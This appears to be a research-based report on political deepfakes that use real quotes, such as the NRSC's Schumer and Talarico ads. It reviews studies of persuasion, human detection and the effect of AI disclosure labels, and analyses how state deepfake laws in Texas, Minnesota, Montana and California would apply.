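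Across all the pairs, vocal delivery shifted voters' choices by an average of 11.4 percentage points, and adding the picture did not increase the shift. The figure probably overstates how much delivery matters in ordinary life, where voters don't have to choose between two takes of the same line. It also averages the size of the shifts regardless of direction, so chance differences may have contributed to it. Still, voters noticed differences in delivery even though both men were practiced speakers who rarely departed far from their usual style.

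For a second experiment, the researchers hired ten actors to read six short political scripts quickly and slowly, in lively and monotonous voices. They then changed the recordings' average pitch and loudness, producing 960 versions. Listeners rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to vote for each speaker.

| Change in delivery, with the same script | Effect on willingness to vote for the speaker |
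|---|---|
| Lively instead of monotonous | +4.4 points |
| Fast instead of slow | +3.4 points |
| Louder | +0.9 points (not statistically significant) |
| Higher average pitch | −1.0 points (not statistically significant) |

The choice of actor made a larger difference. All ten actors read the same scripts, but listeners' average willingness to vote for the most popular was about 14 points higher than for the least popular. A voice clone has to sound like its target, so the makers of a real-quote deepfake cannot swap Schumer's voice for a more or less appealing one. They can change his manner, which made a difference of three or four points for an unknown candidate. The effect would probably be smaller for a party leader many voters have already made up their minds about.

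Pitch may matter more for some speakers than the overall average suggests. In the same experiment, male speakers lost 1.9 points when their pitch was raised, a statistically significant drop, while women's results barely changed. Voters tend to prefer lower voices, and *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences* also reports a significant pitch bias that is stronger when voters judge a man. An ad maker could raise a clone's pitch slightly while keeping the voice recognizable, and listeners might not notice why they liked the politician less. American Scientist's *How Voice Pitch Influences Our Choice of Leaders* (2016) says we are "hardly aware" of such vocal features.

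This evidence supports the claim that delivery is part of the message, but the experiments compared skilled speaking with dull speaking, not a politician who sounded worried with one who sounded delighted by other people's hardship. That untested difference seems more likely than a change in pace to alter a voter's opinion of Schumer.

### Pictures that add no evidence

A picture can make a statement seem truer even if it provides no evidence for it. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which uninformative photos affected how credible people found a claim. One proposed explanation is *processing fluency*, the ease with which people take in information. Information that is easy to process feels familiar, and people mistake that familiarity for a sign of truth.

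This would also apply to a traditional attack ad that lays a quote over a politician's picture. If fluency explains the effect, a moving, talking Schumer might increase it further, because watching someone speak takes less effort than reading. Wittenberg and colleagues suggested a similar reason why video is more believable than text.

Wegmann and colleagues found only mixed support for this explanation. In their first experiment, 333 people watched a short science lesson, either unaltered or with a ghostly double image over it. The double image made the video harder to follow and lowered its credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. But in two later experiments, changes in credibility did not match changes in how easy people found the video to follow. A mild echo on the speech did not reduce credibility, although Newman and Schwarz had earlier found that poor sound quality did.

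Pictures can also affect which qualities people judge. *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?* recounts research by Druckman on the first televised presidential debates, between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon in 1960. People who watched a debate relied more on the candidates' personal traits than people who only listened to it. This effect would help an attack ad about a politician's character more than one about budget details.

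### A synthetic speaker with the same script

Wegmann and colleagues also compared a real speaker with a synthetic one saying the same thing. They made four versions of a seven-and-a-half-minute lesson on viruses: the original recording, one with a synthetic face, one with a synthetic voice, and one with both. After excluding inattentive participants, they had results from 365 Americans.

The original video scored 6.18 out of 7 for credibility and the fully synthetic version 5.64, a drop of about half a standard deviation. Neither the synthetic face nor the synthetic voice reduced credibility significantly by itself. Participants learned just as much from every version of the lesson. Those who thought someone had altered the video tended to find it less credible, whether or not they were right.

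This result suggests that a synthetic speaker may not get the full benefit of video. But the researchers collected their data in September 2023, with tools that produced a small animated face and pasted it over the original. Newer systems make fewer visible errors, so the penalty has probably shrunk. The presenter was also a stranger to viewers, and people who know Schumer might be quicker to notice a poor imitation, or more willing to accept a good one.

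The researchers also generated the face and voice from the original performance, so the synthetic presenter copied its timing and expressions. They therefore tested an artificial look rather than an invented delivery.

In a newer study, deepfakes and authentic videos did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's opinions, according to Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026). The research team filmed two researchers reciting the same script, then used the footage to make deepfakes over a weekend with cheap software on an old laptop, according to TechBuzz News (2026). The script was about a fictional policy issue so that participants would not have partisan opinions about it.

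KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* overstates the Utah result in its title. The study found no significant difference between deepfakes and real videos, but a difference may still exist. KSL reports a sample of 632 people. Even if the researchers had divided them equally between only two groups, a simple comparison would have had a margin of error of about 0.16 standard deviations either way, twice the advantage that political ads had over transcripts in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. The Utah result makes it less likely that deepfakes are much less persuasive than real videos, but it can't show that the two are equally persuasive.

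Neither experiment shows whether watching a deepfake makes viewers like a politician more or less. Both used unknown people who presented their material straightforwardly, and neither included a printed version.

### Deepfakes with invented words

Researchers have measured effects on politicians' reputations mostly with deepfakes of things that never happened. Early results were mixed. *Beyond Credibility* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Dobber and colleagues as evidence that visual fakes can damage political attitudes. In the fall of 2020, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran two survey experiments with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people. Deepfakes made people more negative about their targets, but other forms of fake news and traditional attack ads had similar effects, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news,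 research finds*. Lucas thought partisanship better explained the results, since people are more inclined to doubt a scandal that makes their own party look bad.

A more recent experiment presented the same invented stories about two Irish politicians in different formats. After reading about the event, 6% of participants falsely remembered it, compared with 14% after an audio or video deepfake and 25% after a better deepfake from a paid service, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain text*. The effects on voting intentions were much less consistent. The better deepfake made people 23% less willing to vote for Simon Harris and the audio version made them 31% less willing, but the deepfakes of Mary Lou McDonald had no effect.

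Wittenberg and colleagues found a similar gap between belief and persuasion. The more lifelike format was better at convincing people that something had happened, but did not reliably change how they would vote. The figures for Harris also suggest that a cloned voice can damage a candidate even when no face is shown. Similarly, Damann and colleagues found that adding pictures did little to strengthen the effects of vocal delivery.

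*Beyond Credibility* describes an experiment in which 802 people saw the same politician and the same false message in one of several formats, including a deepfake, a crudely edited video, and real footage with a false context. Participants didn't find the deepfake very credible, but it still misinformed them, as did the crude edit. Only the deepfake worsened their view of the politician.

Similarly, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a *Communication Research* study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor also told Axios that an ad's emotional impact can persist after voters recognize it as synthetic.

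*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) concludes from earlier research that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how people feel about individual politicians. It also mentions a mayoral candidate in Louisiana who partly blamed a deepfake ad for his defeat, though he had little way of knowing whether the ad affected the result.

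The size of these effects probably doesn't apply to real quotes. An invented confession gives viewers false information about a politician, and much of the damage presumably comes from believing it. With a real quote, the text alone already gives voters the damaging information. Measuring what the NRSC's animation added would mean subtracting the effect of the printed quote, which requires an experiment that includes a text version.

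The finding that a fake can do harm without being very credible seems more likely to apply to real quotes. A smirk can put viewers off even if they don't accept a factual claim. Viewers who know that Schumer's expression is synthetic may still remember him smirking if they have no other picture of how he said the line. This is an inference from experiments with invented messages, and nobody has tested it on a real quote.

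Real quotes may even have an advantage over invented ones, because viewers have less reason to reject them. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber analyzed written responses from 601 people who had watched political deepfakes of varying plausibility. When the message was plausible, people who distrusted the video mostly thought the politician was insincere, rather than suspecting whoever had made it.

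Viewers who found the synthetic Schumer smug or insincere might blame the senator himself. A Democrat who looked up the quote hoping to dismiss the ad would find that it was real. If the ad had invented a scandal, the same search would have helped the politician by showing that the claim was false.

### What a small effect means in numbers

Wittenberg and colleagues estimated that watching a political ad, rather than reading its transcript, raised people's belief that the speaker really made the claim by 0.26 standard deviations and their agreement with the claim by 0.08. If 500 of 1,000 readers were fairly sure that the speaker made the claim, and 500 agreed with it, then about 603 of 1,000 viewers would be fairly sure and about 532 would agree, assuming that people's answers follow a bell curve.

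The gain in belief would be smaller for a quote that readers already accepted. If 900 of the 1,000 readers were sure that Schumer had made his remark, perhaps because the text named Punchbowl News, the same shift would add only about 38 people, all of whom would be right that he said it. The experiments don't show how many would also believe that he had grinned.

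## Do viewers notice the fabrication, and do AI labels correct the impression?

Viewers often take a good deepfake for a real recording, and an AI label corrects only part of the mistake. In recent experiments, people asked to spot fakes still accepted more than a quarter of them as real. Many viewers miss small labels, and large ones make people trust the whole ad less. Even a clear warning doesn't stop people from holding a fake video against the person in it. The usual wording, "AI generated", also doesn't make clear that the words in a real-quote deepfake are authentic but the performance is not.

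### Telling a synthetic politician from a real one

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants for *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024). In the first, 501 people judged 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated. Each speech appeared at random as a transcript, a sound clip, a silent video or a combination of these. Guessing would have scored 50%.

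| Format | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% |
| Silent video | 64% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% |
| Sound, with or without subtitles | 81% |
| Video with sound and subtitles | 85% |
| Video with sound | 86% |

People who read only the transcripts did little better than chance. Another 41,313 people who found the same test online judged 43% of the transcripts correctly and 83% of the videos with sound. The researchers concluded that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said.

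The participants had advantages over voters. They knew that half the speeches were fake, and they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Their accuracy rose by 0.12 percentage points with every speech, or nearly four points over the session.

For the second experiment, the researchers remade the fakes with the best software of 2023. The 302 participants identified 83% of the deepfakes in which an actor imitated the president's voice, but only 72% of those with a voice generated from text. Text-to-speech is the simplest way to fake a politician reading a printed quote aloud, so the 72% figure is more relevant to the NRSC's ads.

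### The clue that real words remove

Viewers can spot a fake by noticing that the politician would never say such a thing. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) includes this among the clues that come from knowledge rather than from sight or hearing. When Trump posted a video of Schumer swearing and announcing that nobody liked Democrats anymore, viewers could doubt it from the words alone.

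A real quote doesn't help viewers notice that the footage is fabricated. Schumer did say "Every day gets better for us," so it sounds like him, and a viewer who looks it up and finds it is real may then trust the footage as well.

Judging by the transcripts in Groh and colleagues' first experiment, losing this clue makes little difference to viewers, because most people couldn't use it. But those fabricated speeches were sober presidential addresses. Attack ads use the most startling quotes their makers can find. If "God is non-binary" had been invented, viewers might well have rejected it as too convenient for Talarico's opponents. A supporter who finds the real quote out of character may also wrongly decide that the NRSC made it up.

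Because the quotes are real, viewers have to detect the fake from how the words are delivered. The experiments suggest that people are fairly good at this, but the software keeps getting better at imitating delivery. Hany Farid told Dale that the Talarico deepfake was "hyper-realistic" and that he did not think most people would immediately recognize it as fake.

### Newer tests, and one older comparison

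Chen and Goh showed 195 young adults four short videos each, drawn from ten real clips of public figures and ten deepfakes found on sites such as YouTube. Participants correctly identified 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes. Their confidence was almost the same for real and fake videos, 3.57 and 3.56 on a five-point scale, so people who were fooled had little sense of it. Nearly nine in ten participants were in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through social media, so the results may not hold for older voters.

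Results for voices vary much more. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 earlier studies, many of which found accuracy between 60% and 80%. The method of making the fakes could change average accuracy by up to 20 points. In one study, listeners found complex speech easier to recognize as fake than simple speech, so a sentence as plain as Schumer's may be harder to detect.

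Knowing the speaker doesn't necessarily help people detect a cloned voice. In one of the reviewed studies, listeners recognized a clone of a professor they knew as fake only 37% of the time. The lowest figure, 16%, was for clips that mixed real and synthetic speech. Participants chose among three answers instead of two, but the result still raises concern about ads that combine genuine footage with a fake politician.

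Figures from before 2024 are out of date because the software has since improved. In 2023, *Warning* reported that listeners caught 73% of speech deepfakes and correctly identified 68% of real clips as real. Hearing five examples of fakes beforehand improved their performance only slightly.

In that study, listeners who heard a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence together picked out the fake 86% of the time. Voters could make that comparison for the "Christian who hates Christianity" line in Paxton's ad, but not for Talarico's old posts.

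### People who aren't looking for fakes

Most of these experiments ask people to judge whether something is real, which few voters do while scrolling. Groh and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lovato and colleagues that came closer to ordinary viewing. Participants answered questions about how likable the videos were before learning that they had to say whether the person was real. They were right 51% of the time. The videos showed unknown people, so viewers might do better with Schumer.

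Some viewers become suspicious without prompting. In their final experiment, Groh and colleagues only asked people what came to mind after each speech, and those who could see and hear the speaker were still better at separating real speeches from fabricated ones than those who read a transcript.

Distraction may hinder detection less than one might expect. Gohsen and colleagues asked 30 people to identify clones of well-known newsreaders' voices while doing a simple memory task, which did not generally make them less accurate. They did better when related news footage played alongside the voice. But the experiment was very small, and because participants knew they were supposed to catch fakes, it doesn't show how well unsuspecting viewers would notice them.

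In a Scripps News and Talker Research poll, 43% of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the 2026 campaign (Rafferty 2026, *Scripps News poll*). This figure is self-reported, not a measured error rate. It leaves out people who were fooled and never found out, and it may include some who were thinking of ads that only confused them.

### Do people see the label?

Even Farid missed the label when he first watched the Talarico ad, he told Dale. He thought that someone scrolling through X or YouTube was "simply not going to notice" faint, small type in the corner. This is only one expert's anecdote, but he was probably watching more carefully than most of the ad's audience.

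An experiment by the AAPC Foundation supports him on type size. Many viewers failed to notice a disclaimer in small type, according to Campaigns & Elections. The foundation's poll of likely voters found a similar lack of awareness outside advertising. About four in ten said they had got election information from an AI-generated search summary, but only 53% of those had been aware that AI wrote it, Greenwood reported.

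An AI label can work without staying on screen for the whole ad. EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers* reports that MediaScience, an advertising research company, tested four label formats on commercial video ads with 900 Americans: text for the first three seconds, text from the fourth to the sixth second, text throughout, and an icon throughout. All four made people more aware that the advertiser had used AI, according to TV Technology's *Study*. The Talarico label was visible for most of 85 seconds, so its problem was more likely its size and faintness than its duration.

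A label can correct only people who notice it. Suppose a share *m* of viewers would mistake the ad for a real recording without a label. If a share *n* of those viewers notice the label, and a share *c* of those who notice it change their minds, the share of all viewers still mistaken is *m*(1 − *nc*). If *m* is 28%, as with the text-to-speech deepfakes in Groh and colleagues' second experiment, 280 of 1,000 viewers would be mistaken without a label. If 40% of those 280 noticed the label and all who noticed it changed their minds, 168 would still be mistaken. If only half of those who noticed it changed their minds, 224 would still be mistaken.

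The 40% and 50% are made-up figures, since nobody has measured them for the NRSC's ads. But the calculation shows why improving a label's wording does little good when most people overlook the label.

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that warnings did not help people spot the irregularities in a video for themselves. They had to take the warning on trust, and the researchers feared that people might dismiss warnings as politically biased. This should be less of a problem when a campaign labels its own ad. The NRSC, for example, had no obvious reason to pretend that a real video of Schumer was fake. Viewers could more easily suspect bias in a warning that a platform or fact-checker adds later.

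### The mock mayoral ad

The AAPC Foundation's experiment is the closest test of how an AI label affects a political ad. A bipartisan group of consultants worked with the foundation to produce a mock ad for a local mayoral election, in which a candidate promotes himself and contrasts himself with his opponent. One version used no AI. The other had the same script, but AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions.

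Different respondents watched each version with or without the sentence "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence." That made four conditions:

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| **Human delivery** | Ordinary ad | Ordinary ad with a false or misleading notice |
| **AI delivery** | Undisclosed AI ad | Disclosed AI ad |

Respondents recorded their reactions moment by moment. As soon as the disclaimer appeared, approval of the message "declined sharply", according to the study, while attention rose. The foundation called the disclaimer a "cognitive speed bump" that made viewers examine the ad more closely and skeptically. The larger version of the text measurably reduced trust. People familiar with the technology were less likely to report losing trust.

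Campaign Trend Podcast's *The Disclaimer Effect*, an interview with the AAPC's Julie Sweet, describes AI disclaimers as reliably lowering credibility even on ads made by traditional means. Those ads had no strange voice or stiff face to make viewers suspicious, so they were reacting to the disclaimer itself.

A generic label may not correct the specific mistake in a real-quote deepfake. Ideally, a viewer of the Schumer ad would believe that he made the remark but doubt that he said it on camera with a grin. If the label lowers trust in everything, the viewer may also doubt the remark, which would replace one false belief with another that suits Schumer. Stanford law professor Nate Persily told Axios that he worried less about AI duping people than about bad actors dismissing real things as deepfakes. A label that casts doubt on a genuine quote makes such dismissals easier.

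The experiment's synthetic speaker was the candidate whose ad it was, so lower trust in the speaker also meant lower trust in the sponsor. In the Schumer ad, the speaker is the sponsor's opponent, so viewers who distrust the synthetic Schumer might think worse of the real one, or of the NRSC for fabricating the footage. Campaigns & Elections gives no sample size and no figure for the drop in trust, so it's impossible to tell how large the effect was or how precisely the foundation measured it. The magazine also doesn't report how the AI and human versions compared without disclaimers, which would have shown the effect of the synthetic delivery alone.

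The sponsor had an interest in the result because the AAPC represents people who make political ads and would have to label them. Sweet, its director of advocacy, used the findings to warn policymakers about disclosure laws. The foundation also chose to test the least descriptive and most generic disclosure that existing state laws required. Testing it was reasonable, since campaigns have to use such wording, but the poor result doesn't show that a more informative label would do as badly.

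New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which has no stake in the ad business, found a similar loss of trust. It showed about a thousand people ads for fictional candidates, and those who saw an AI disclaimer rated the promoted candidate as less trustworthy and less appealing, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Scott Babwah Brennen, discussing the study in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), said the effects were largest among viewers from the candidate's own party. Viewers from the other party already rated the ads poorly, leaving little room for a further drop.

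Labels seem to harm commercial ads less than political ones. MediaScience tested four labels and found that none significantly reduced brand choice, memory of the ad or liking for it. People may care less about whether a product ad is real than whether a candidate is. The difference may also come from wording, since the foundation's disclaimer contained the word "manipulated", which is close to an accusation. Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Transparency*, argue that stronger wording about automation makes an ad seem less authentic, particularly when the label comes before the ad.

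### A fake can still count against someone

An ad's content can still influence people even when they approve of the ad less. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral failing. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake, which was much clearer than the one in the corner of the Talarico ad. The video continued to influence people despite the warning.

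*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes two further experiments, in which a witness in a deepfake accuses somebody else. A specific warning made participants think the video was less reliable and more likely to be fake, but it only partly reduced the video's effect on how guilty they thought the accused was.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the warning by giving participants reasons to distrust the witness, but this didn't work. The warning reduced judgments of guilt more when the witness had seemed highly credible, perhaps because a doubtful witness had less influence to begin with. A warning on an attack ad may therefore not be much more effective when viewers already think the politician or the sponsor is dishonest.

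In these experiments, the confession never happened and the video was the only evidence for it, so any influence that remained after the warning was a mistake. Schumer did make the remark in the ad, so someone who thinks less of him after reading the label may simply be responding to his real words, and no label should be expected to prevent that. A label does need to correct the impression left by the grin and the repetition. Measuring that impression would again require a comparison with the plain text of the quote.

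*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that labels can fail to weaken a message that contains no fake footage. Its experiment tested written arguments about public policy on 1,601 Americans. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that a label could in principle have made readers either more skeptical or more trusting. Being persuaded by a labeled argument is easier to defend than continuing to believe a fake confession, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, just as the authenticity of a quote doesn't depend on who repeats it.

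### What a better label would tell viewers

Viewers seem to disagree about how much of an ad a generic AI label covers. *AI Kills Trust and Followers Don't Matter Anymore* (Ryan, 2026) reports that some viewers in the AAPC Foundation's study thought a disclaimer meant the whole ad was fake, while others thought it meant a small edit. Ryan runs an influencer-marketing company and was promoting real people as an alternative to AI, so his summary is not impartial. But the AAPC Foundation's own announcement of a presentation of the results, *Disclosed But Not Understood* (2026), also suggests that voters may not read disclaimers as policymakers intended.

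Longer disclosures are not always clearer. Dale reported that an earlier ad from Ken Paxton's campaign showed a synthetic John Cornyn dancing with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett, and that small text at the end disclosed that "certain video" in the ad was AI satire. Viewers who read the text still had to decide which footage was AI-generated.

AAPC's *Meaningful Disclosure Framework*, a professional standard for the association's members, proposes more specific labels. "Synthetic voice" is for generated or cloned audio in which "the words may be the speaker's own; the recording is not." "Re-enactment" means that the event happened but the footage is not a recording of it, and "dramatization" means that the events did not occur as shown. The table compares what a viewer of the Schumer ad could reasonably work out from these and other labels. The last two labels in the table are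 possible wordings that nobody appears to have used.

| Label | Are the words real? | Is the recording real? | Is the delivery real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI generated" | Unclear | Probably not, though perhaps only part is fake | Unclear |
| "Synthetic voice" | Unclear | The sound isn't | Unclear |
| "Re-enactment" | Apparently | No | Apparently based on the original |
| "Dramatization" | Unclear | No | Probably not |
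| "Real quote, never recorded" | Yes | No | Unclear |
| "Real quote from Punchbowl News. AI voice and expression." | Yes | No | No |

"Re-enactment" is a poor label for this ad because it encourages viewers to think that the NRSC knew how Schumer had looked and sounded. It would be worse for Talarico's posts, because he never read them aloud and so there was no event to re-enact. "Dramatization" suits those better, and the NRSC's narrator used a similar phrase, "a dramatic reading". But viewers wouldn't learn from that word that the posts are authentic or that the NRSC wrote the remarks between them.

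The four-word label "Real quote, never recorded" suits a short ad because it quickly distinguishes the real words from the fabricated footage, but it could be false. Schumer was talking to a journalist, who may have recorded the interview even though Punchbowl published only text. Naming the source is safer and lets viewers look up the rest of his answer.

The AAPC's framework also has a test for whether an ad needs a label, and it gives different results for different parts of the Schumer ad. Members first ask whether the content implies a factual claim, then whether they have independent evidence for it. The ad implies that Schumer made the remark, and the Punchbowl article proves that he did, so under the framework a label is optional and the makers should cite their source. The ad also implies that he grinned, for which the NRSC had no evidence. Members must then ask whether the content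 itself is "doing the work of evidence". If it is, they should not distribute it, even with a label.

The framework is not quite consistent about such cases. In one of its examples, a campaign alters a photograph to make an opponent look disheveled, and the framework recommends the label "Image altered" rather than a ban. A false grin is arguably the same kind of alteration. The six remarks that the NRSC added to Talarico's posts are a simpler case, because the framework rules out synthetic audio of words an opponent never said, even if the campaign clearly discloses it.

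Nobody seems to have tested a label that says the quote is real and the performance is synthetic. The AAPC Foundation tested one generic sentence, and MediaScience varied the timing and form of its labels on product ads. A useful experiment would show people the same real-quote deepfake with no label, with "AI generated" and with a specific label, then ask whether the politician made the remark and whether he made it on camera in that manner. A good label would reduce belief that he was filmed saying it that way without reducing belief that he said it. Most existing studies measure trust instead, and a fall in trust could mean either that viewers understood the ad or that they stopped believing any of it.

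### Would a sponsor accept one?

The NRSC labeled both of its ads, so Megan Sullivan's claim in Campaigns & Elections that the committee would not stand behind a labeled ad was wrong if taken literally. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, saw the Talarico label as part of a trend. She told Dale that campaigns were starting to treat synthetic media as something they could use openly "as long as viewers are told what they're seeing".

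Sullivan thought the mark on the Schumer ad wasn't enough, so her argument is about labels that people would notice. The NRSC's record doesn't refute that argument, because both of its labels were small and easy to miss. In the foundation's experiment, viewers trusted the ad less when the label was in large type, and many missed it in small type. That suggests a motive for using small type, but it doesn't show that the NRSC chose the size for that reason, and small print is common in political advertising anyway.

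The NRSC's defense, that the ad only visualized Schumer's words, provides a better test of her argument. If that is true, a prominent caption naming Punchbowl and explaining that AI supplied the voice and expression should barely weaken the ad, because the quote would be as damaging as before. A sponsor who refused such a caption would be admitting that some of the ad's value came from viewers not knowing this. The NRSC has not yet had to choose between a conspicuous label and no ad, but a law prescribing the label's size could force that choice.

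## Do laws and platform rules treat a real quote in a fake video as a deepfake?

Some laws and platform rules probably do, but no court appears to have ruled on such an ad. Many rules cover media in which a politician appears to say or do something that he or she did not. Schumer did say "Every day gets better for us", but he did not do what the NRSC's video shows him doing, so a rule's exact wording can decide whether it covers the video. Added commentary is an easier case because the politician never said or wrote it.

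So far, the timing of the videos has mattered more than the wording of the laws. Most state laws apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*. The NRSC posted its Schumer video more than a year before the 2026 midterms and its Talarico video almost eight months before them. Schumer's seat isn't up until 2028, so he wasn't a candidate.

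### Bans and labeling duties

In March 2026, Reuters reported that 28 states had laws on AI in political ads, citing Ilana Beller of the consumer group Public Citizen. The November 2026 study *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* counted 26, but it covered only laws enacted from 2019 to 2025 that prohibit deceptive or harmful AI content in elections or require its disclosure. Beller's count could include laws outside that scope, such as those passed in early 2026 or those with a broader subject.

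Neither figure shows how many laws states can enforce. The study describes California's AB 2839 in the present tense, although a federal judge had struck it down in August 2025.

Most of these laws allow a campaign to run a deepfake if it carries the right label. The study found that 24 states required labels. Texas and Minnesota have outright bans, with no exception for labeled videos. Montana's law falls in between, prohibiting certain deepfakes unless the maker adds a prescribed label. AB 2839 was closer to a ban, because a label exempted only satire, parody and candidates' depictions of themselves.

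### What four state laws cover

The 2019 Texas law, part of the state's *Election Code*, defines a "deep fake video" as one "created with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality". It is a crime to make such a video and cause it to be published within 30 days of an election with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The maximum penalty is a year in jail, according to Dale.

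Talarico never read his old posts to a camera for the NRSC, so the action in the video did not occur even though the words are his. A defense lawyer could argue that the relevant action is making the statement, which Talarico did in writing. But the Texas definition concerns what a video appears to depict and doesn't mention words or statements, so the prosecution would probably have the stronger argument. The defense would be a little stronger for the Schumer video, because Schumer did speak his sentence aloud to a reporter.

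Intent to deceive would be much harder to prove. The NRSC labeled the Talarico ad, called it a "dramatic reading" and issued a press release about its use of AI. A prosecutor might argue that the NRSC made the label faint so that viewers would miss it. Intent would be easier to prove for the six added remarks, which did not appear in any post. The law also covers only video, so it would not apply to a radio ad with a cloned voice.

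Minnesota's ban is broader in some respects. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, a deepfake can be a video, sound recording or image. It must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it shows the speech or conduct of someone who "did not in fact engage in such speech or conduct". Spreading a deepfake violates the ban only if the person knows it is one or recklessly disregards the possibility, lacks the depicted person's consent, and intends to injure a candidate or influence an election. The ban applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and once absentee voting has started.

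Whether this definition covers a verbatim reading depends on what "such speech" means. If it means the words, both Schumer and Talarico engaged in it, since American law generally counts writing as speech. If it means the act of speaking shown in the video, neither did. A prosecutor could also rely on the word "conduct," because Talarico did not stand before a Texas flag and read his posts aloud. The added remarks don't raise this question, because Talarico neither wrote nor said them.

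The Minnesota law has no exception for labeled videos, but a prominent label could stop a reasonable person from believing the footage, which would take the ad outside the law's definition of a deepfake. The definition also excludes material that depends on another person's skill as an impersonator. An ad using an actor indistinguishable from Schumer could therefore be legal even if the same ad made with AI might not be.

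Minnesota officials have described the state's law in broader terms than the statute uses. The Minnesota Secretary of State's leaflet *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024) says that deepfakes "realistically impersonate someone" without consent or knowledge. Any deepfake of an opponent speaking a real quote would fit that description, but a court would apply the statute rather than the leaflet.

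The Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) has two alternative tests. A deepfake must be intended to injure a candidate's or party's reputation or otherwise deceive a voter, and it must also do one of the following:

- appear to a reasonable person to show someone "saying or doing something that did not occur in reality"
- give a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" of someone's appearance, action or speech than the unaltered original image or recording would

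The first test leaves the same doubt about verbatim readings as the laws in Texas and Minnesota. The second could cover an invented delivery, but only if there is a recording to compare it with. Punchbowl published Schumer's remark as text, and Talarico typed his posts. Paxton's "King James" ad would be easier to test, because a podcast recording shows how Talarico said he was "a Christian who hates Christianity". But Montana exempts satire and parody, and Paxton's campaign would certainly cite the ad's mock scripture.

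Montana's ban applies only to deepfakes of candidates or parties on the ballot, in the 60 days before voting begins. A campaign can avoid the ban by including a notice that the material has been "significantly edited by artificial intelligence" and shows speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". In a video, the notice must be readable throughout and take up at least 4% of the picture's height, which would have ruled out the faint type on the Talarico ad. But the wording suits invented quotes better than real ones. If a video used a politician's exact words, the notice could reasonably lead viewers to conclude that the politician had never said them.

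California's AB 2839 regulated "materially deceptive" content, a term that several other states also use. The term covered digitally created or modified media that would falsely appear to be "an authentic record of the content depicted in the media". Any realistic real-quote deepfake meets that description, since it looks like a recording and isn't one. But for videos of candidates, the law also required the video to be reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and to portray the candidate doing or saying something the candidate "did not do or say". That last requirement raises the question of whether the law covered a fake video of a candidate saying words they really said.

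The table applies the four definitions, leaving aside the time limits. These are interpretations of the texts, and a court could disagree.

| Law | Verbatim reading | Reading with added commentary | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Probably covered, if the maker intended to deceive | Covered, if the maker intended to deceive | No exemption, but evidence against an intent to deceive |
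| Minnesota | Arguable, since the speech is real but the conduct is not | Covered, if realistic enough | No exemption, but a prominent label may prevent belief |
| Montana | Arguable | Covered, unless it is satire or parody | The prescribed label makes it legal |
| California AB 2839 (struck down) | Arguable | Covered, if likely to harm the candidate | No exemption, unless the ad was satire or parody |

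### Attempts to change the Texas law

A proposed labeling law in Texas would have avoided much of this uncertainty. In 2025, the Texas House passed a bill requiring disclosure in political ads that use AI or substantially alter real images, but it stalled in the Senate, The Texas Tribune reported. As the Tribune described the bill, disclosure would have depended on how a campaign made the ad, not on whether the politician had said the words.

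Talarico, then a member of the Texas House, proposed his own changes in the same session. His bill, *H.B. No. 2795*, would have removed the 30-day limit, so the law would have applied to the NRSC's ad about him the following March. It would also have moved the intent to deceive from the definition of a deepfake to the definition of the crime. That would have made it easier to call the NRSC's video a deepfake, but a prosecutor would still have had to prove intent.

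Another version of the text before the Texas Legislature referred to an action that "the person did not perform" instead of one that did not "occur in reality". This wording would have helped a little with real quotes, because "perform" puts the focus on what the politician did in front of the supposed camera.

Another proposal in the Texas Legislature went further. It would have covered images, video, text and sound, including recorded speech, that someone created or modified with AI, intending to deceive. It dropped the requirement that the depicted action never happened, so the Schumer video could have counted even though his sentence was real, as long as its maker intended to deceive. None of these changes appears in the current Texas statute.

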